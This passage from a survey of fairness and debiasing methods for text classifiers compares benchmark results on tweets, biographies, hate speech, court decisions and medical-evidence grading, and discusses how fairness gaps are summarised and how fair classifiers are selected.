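| Shortest distance, ideal of 82% | Q, strong |

Shen and colleagues describe the ideal as the best performance and fairness achievable on the dataset, but the distances they report match an ideal of 100% for both. Distance also gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of the gap, which may not reflect the harm each kind of error does. The developer should therefore choose the rule in advance, apply it to validation data and keep the test data for the final figures.

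### Turning many gaps into one number

The gap is itself a summary, and the way of summarising can also change the winner. Han and colleagues show that many published summaries are versions of the generalised mean:

*M*(*p*) = ( (1/*n*) Σ *v*ᵢ^*p* )^(1/*p*)

The values *v*ᵢ are the gaps. With *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean, with *p* = 2 it gives the root mean square, and as *p* grows the result approaches the largest gap. Suppose one model has gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 16 points in four occupations, and another has a gap of 8 points in each. The first model has a smaller mean (7 against 8) but a larger root mean square (8.7 against 8).

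A paper can report ratios instead of differences. TPRs of 40% and 50% differ by as much as TPRs of 80% and 90%, but the ratio is 0.80 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. Han and colleagues ask researchers to state, with reasons, which error measure they use, whether they compare groups by difference or by ratio, and how they combine the results over groups and then over classes. They also ask for the number of examples in each combination of group and label.

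### The fairlib benchmark

Shen and colleagues compared eight methods, including several from earlier sections. Balanced training resamples the data so that groups are equally common within each label. One of the three adversarial methods also gives its diverse adversaries the true label. FairBatch evens out the groups' losses by changing the mix of groups in each training batch, and loss adjustment evens them out within each label by changing the training loss. The tasks were to classify sentiment in tweets, with dialect as the protected attribute, and occupation in BiasBios, with gender as the protected attribute. The gap is in percentage points, and the distance is measured from 100% accuracy and no gap. The figures are averages of five runs, except for INLP, which was run once.

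| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Gap | Distance | Biographies: accuracy | Gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 38.8 | 47.7 | 82.3% | 14.9 | 23.2 |
| Balanced training | 75.4% | 12.3 | 27.5 | 83.8% | 9.5 | 18.7 |
| One adversary | 75.6% | 10.7 | 26.6 | 81.7% | 9.3 | 20.5 |
| Diverse adversaries | 75.6% | 9.6 | 26.3 | 81.9% | 9.4 | 20.4 |
| Diverse adversaries with label | 75.0% | 9.1 | 26.6 | 81.9% | 11.0 | 21.2 |
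| FairBatch | 75.1% | 9.5 | 26.7 | 82.2% | 10.5 | 20.6 |
| Contrastive learning | 75.7% | 12.2 | 27.2 | 82.1% | 15.7 | 23.9 |
| Loss adjustment | 75.3% | 10.8 | 27.0 | 81.8% | 11.1 | 21.4 |
| INLP | 73.3% | 14.4 | 30.3 | 82.3% | 11.4 | 21.0 |

Ranked by distance, diverse adversaries came first on the tweets and second on the biographies. Balanced training came first on the biographies but seventh on the tweets, where all the methods except INLP were so close that their order means little. Contrastive learning cut the gap by two thirds on the tweets but slightly widened it on the biographies.

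Loss adjustment ranked seventh on the biographies in the table, which used a setting chosen by distance. After looking at the whole curve, however, Shen and colleagues concluded that it could be the best choice for that dataset, because it achieved a much smaller gap than the other methods at similar accuracy.

Members of the fairlib team had also helped develop six of the eight methods. The shared code makes unequal treatment of the methods less likely, but a comparison by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

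### Nine methods on hate speech

A benchmark with only one measure of bias cannot detect whether a method has made bias worse by another measure. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang and colleagues used four measures. They fine-tuned BERT on comments from Civil Comments and tried six methods: balancing groups, balancing groups and labels, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), Attanasio's attention penalty, and Causal-Debias, which is based on causal invariant learning. They also prompted the language model Qwen3-4B with a definition of hate speech, then added solved examples, a "fairness imagination" prompt or a fairness instruction.

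The groups were black and white people, women and men, and Christians, Muslims and Jews. Within each attribute, every group had the same number of test comments. For race and gender, the disparity is the difference between the two groups. For religion, it is the sum of the three groups' distances from the average, so it can't be compared with the race and gender disparities. Individual unfairness is a counterfactual gap, the average change in the predicted label's probability when the identity terms change. Each cell gives the figures for race, gender and religion, in percentage points.

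| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy disparity | FPR disparity | FNR disparity | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | | | | | |
| None | 78.4 / 88.1 / 85.9 | 2.1 / 3.3 / 18.1 | 0.5 / 0.0 / 5.8 | 10.0 / 12.0 / 30.9 | 3.2 / 0.7 / 1.3 |
| Balanced groups | 79.3 / 87.3 / 86.8 | 3.1 / 2.8 / 13.5 | 0.3 / 1.7 / 11.5 | 10.5 / 5.4 / 30.3 | 3.8 / 0.4 / 2.0 |
| Balanced groups and labels | 78.0 / 87.0 / 85.8 | 1.8 / 2.8 / 14.7 | 2.4 / 1.0 / 3.1 | 10.6 / 7.3 / 33.1 | 4.4 / 1.0 / 0.7 |
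| CDA | 76.8 / 86.7 / 84.8 | 2.4 / 3.6 / 14.1 | 5.9 / 2.0 / 5.7 | 18.5 / 7.6 / 24.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.9 |
| Dropout | 78.5 / 88.2 / 85.0 | 2.3 / 2.1 / 15.7 | 0.8 / 1.5 / 5.9 | 10.8 / 3.5 / 27.2 | 3.4 / 0.5 / 1.5 |
| Attention penalty | 79.2 / 87.7 / 84.9 | 2.6 / 2.1 / 15.1 | 1.0 / 0.1 / 5.0 | 11.7 / 7.1 / 26.5 | 3.0 / 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Causal-Debias | 78.8 / 86.2 / 86.4 | 0.0 / 2.7 / 16.4 | 3.9 / 0.5 / 8.8 | 8.0 / 10.7 / 30.5 | 3.8 / 0.5 / 2.1 |
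| **Qwen3-4B** | | | | | |
| Definition only | 69.6 / 79.8 / 77.5 | 0.6 / 0.0 / 17.4 | 7.1 / 1.4 / 21.1 | 13.3 / 3.7 / 5.2 | 2.6 / 2.4 / 3.3 |
| Solved examples | 70.2 / 80.7 / 79.5 | 1.8 / 0.7 / 18.9 | 10.0 / 2.5 / 19.3 | 11.9 / 9.2 / 5.6 | 3.2 / 3.3 / 3.8 |
| Fairness imagination | 71.2 / 80.4 / 80.8 | 0.9 / 1.0 / 18.3 | 4.0 / 2.1 / 10.5 | 11.6 / 9.2 / 4.3 | 3.0 / 3.2 / 2.2 |
| Fairness instruction | 70.4 / 79.8 / 80.5 | 0.6 / 1.4 / 19.3 | 4.3 / 0.4 / 4.7 | 11.1 / 5.2 / 5.1 | 2.0 / 1.8 / 1.7 |

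None of the nine improved every measure. Four bias measures for each of three attributes give twelve comparisons with the untreated model, and each BERT method did better than that model in five to seven of them, about what chance would produce. This count is crude, since BERT's FPR disparity for gender was already 0.03 points and could hardly shrink. Some effects were consistent across methods. For example, all six reduced BERT's FNR disparity for gender, and five of the six increased it for race.

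Fairness measures conflict most sharply in CDA's results for race. Individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50 points, while the FNR disparity rose from 10.04 to 18.45 and the FPR disparity from 0.50 to 5.88. The accuracy disparity barely changed, because one kind of error can offset the other. With Causal-Debias, BERT had exactly equal accuracy on comments about black and white people, but its FPR differed by 4 points between the two groups and its FNR by 8.

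The fairness instruction did best, improving eight of the twelve figures without reducing overall accuracy. It cut Qwen's FPR disparity for religion from 21.1 to 4.7 points, but the accuracy disparity for religion rose slightly. Solved examples improved only two of the twelve figures. Wang and colleagues found similarly inconsistent results with other models and a second dataset.

### What explanations can and cannot do

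The same study tested whether explanations of predictions could help. An explanation here is a score for how much each word contributed to the prediction, like the one in Kennedy and colleagues' penalty. Wang and colleagues swapped identity terms and checked whether the predictions that depended heavily on those terms were also the ones that changed most.

The better explanation methods identified unfair predictions well. One flagged the half of Qwen's predictions on race that relied most on identity terms. These had an average individual unfairness of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the other half. Asking a language model to judge whether predictions were biased worked worse. Qwen labeled only 86 of 4,000 predictions as biased, and those were less unfair than the rest. The explanation methods' results don't show that they can find errors caused by proxies, because the score they give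 a word and the swap test both measure a response to the identity term.

Explanations were not reliable for choosing between models. The researchers ranked the treated and untreated models by their average reliance on identity terms in validation comments. No explanation method consistently predicted the ranking on the test set as well as measuring individual unfairness on the validation comments, which usually takes less computation. For the group gaps, neither explanations nor the gaps measured on the validation comments predicted the test ranking better than chance. The validation sets had 500 comments for race and gender and 200 for religion, too few to estimate a gap precisely.

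Explanations were more useful in training. Penalising reliance on identity terms reduced the FNR disparity for every attribute, often with little loss of accuracy. An earlier study by Dimanov and others had less favourable results. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning, because they chose the penalty's strength using both accuracy and fairness, while the earlier team used accuracy alone. Wang and colleagues also chose a separate model for each bias measure, so one deployed model might not have all the improvements they report.

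### Court decisions

Toxic comments and biographies are short, and the groups in them are mostly genders, races and religions. In *FairLex*, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) tested debiasing on court decisions in five languages. The tasks were to predict violations found by the European Court of Human Rights, the topics of US Supreme Court cases, the outcomes of Swiss appeals and the severity of crimes in Chinese cases. The groups included applicants of different ages and genders, as well as cases that differed in region, language or area of law.

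The team compared ordinary training with group DRO, an adversary and two related methods, including V-REx, which adds the variance of the groups' losses to the total loss. Many differences between groups were large, and no method reduced them consistently. The test cases were more recent than the training cases. For the US court, the training decisions dated from 1946 to 1982 and the test decisions from 1991 to 2016. Testing on later cases is harder than testing on a random split, and closer to what a deployed classifier faces.

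El Kacemi and colleagues also worked with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Their penalty pushed apart the embeddings in each of 38 pairs of opposite words for warmth and competence, two dimensions along which people stereotype groups. Over five seeds, the average gap in selection rates rose from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender and fell from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity. Neither change was close to the reduction of 0.05 they had set as meaningful. Stronger and weaker penalties did no better, and neither did pairs such as "man" and "woman".

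The result for gender is weak, because the team identified the groups by keywords and only 69 of the 1,000 test judgments contained none of the gender terms. For ethnicity, the two groups had 136 and 864 judgments. El Kacemi and colleagues also cite a study by Brandl and others that grouped the same court's cases by the accused state and tested five other methods. Those methods did not consistently produce fairer models.

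### Grading medical research

*Promoting Fairness in Classification of Quality of Medical Evidence* (Šuster, Baldwin and Verspoor, 2023) studies two classifiers that help reviewers assess medical research. One grades the quality of a body of evidence, and the other predicts from an abstract whether a clinical trial has a low risk of methodological flaws. The protected attributes are the participants' sex and the medical area. Without debiasing, the true positive rate (TPR) ranged from 47% to 84% across medical areas, so good research in some fields was much more likely to go unrecognised.

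For each method, the researchers chose the settings that came closest to the ideal on F1, fairness and how well the classifier could defer uncertain cases. Deferral matters because a model treated for bias can have less reliable confidence, as Surana's reweighted model did. The table shows how each method changed the fairness score, which is 100 minus a measure of how much the true positive rate varies between groups.

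| Method | Quality of evidence: sex | Quality of evidence: area | Trial flaws: sex | Trial flaws: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated score | 94.0 | 86.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| Downsampling | −0.5 | +1.1 | −8.3 | −1.5 |
| Resampling | −2.0 | +0.9 | −2.3 | −0.2 |
| Reweighting | −11.7 | +1.3 | +4.5 | −0.4 |
| One adversary | −0.6 | +1.3 | −2.6 | −1.5 |
| Diverse adversaries | +0.9 | +0.3 | −5.6 | −1.7 |
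| Contrastive learning | +3.0 | +2.3 | +4.7 | −1.2 |

All six methods improved fairness in the second test and reduced it in the fourth. Contrastive learning improved fairness in three of the four tests, but it lowered F1 from 71.8 to 40.8 in the first. In the third, the two methods that raised the fairness score did so by lowering the TPR for trials on men, on women and on both sexes together.

The team then chose the settings for the second classifier by fairness alone. For sex, three of the six methods scored a perfect 100 for fairness, but F1 fell from 65.6 to 41.9 in all three. Those models had probably given every trial the same label, which makes the TPR equal for all groups and the classifier useless. Šuster and colleagues suggest setting a minimum TPR for each group, or keeping the untreated classifier for groups on which it already performs well.

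### A narrow base of evidence

Hort and colleagues' survey of debiasing methods for tabular data shows that many comparisons are limited. Of the 324 publications with experiments, 77% used the Adult dataset of US census records and 51% used the COMPAS dataset on reoffending. Publications used 2.7 datasets on average, 70% tested their method on only one type of classifier, and 45% used a single fairness measure, although the literature contained 109. Among publications on methods that change the training data, 44% did not compare their method with any other debiasing method.

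Only four publications included a baseline classifier that gives everyone the same label. A method has to be more accurate than this baseline to be worth using, so the comparison would expose failures like the one in the medical experiment.

The survey covers work up to July 2022. Text researchers have borrowed from that work, such as Kamiran and Calders' weights, but they favour their own small set of datasets. Much of the evidence on methods for text classifiers comes from BiasBios, Civil Comments and the happy and sad tweets.

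### Choosing between ready-made classifiers in use

A company that rents language models may have dozens to choose from and no labelled test set. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, choose between them while they work. Each new case goes to one model, whose record then grows by one result. The aim is to find the model with the highest utility:

*U* = accuracy − λ × gap − cost

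The weight λ is the number of points of accuracy the company would give up to shrink the gap by one point. Suppose two models cost the same, but the first has an accuracy of 90% and a gap of 8 points, while the second has an accuracy of 87% and a gap of 2 points. With λ = 1, the second model scores higher, 85 to 82. With λ = 0.2, the first scores higher, 88.4 to 86.6.

Thompson sampling uses each model's record so far to draw a plausible accuracy and gap for it, then sends the case to the model whose draw gives the highest utility. Draws for a model with a short record vary widely, so it sometimes has the highest utility and gets another trial. Models that keep doing badly receive fewer and fewer cases.

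In a test with 56 language models and 50,000 toxicity decisions, Thompson sampling chose models that were on average 1.9 points less accurate than the best one when accuracy was the only aim. Using the models in turn gave an average loss of 16.7 points. When the only aim was to reduce the gap between groups, the losses were 0.5 points for Thompson sampling and 12.9 points for using the models in turn. Thompson sampling's advantage was smaller with 10,000 decisions or fewer and when the true labels arrived late. A rare group also slows it down, because that group's rates take longer to estimate.

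The experiments measured the gap by demographic parity. Kher and colleagues explain how to use equalized odds instead, but the gap can then be updated only once the true label is known. Both versions require knowing which group each case belongs to.
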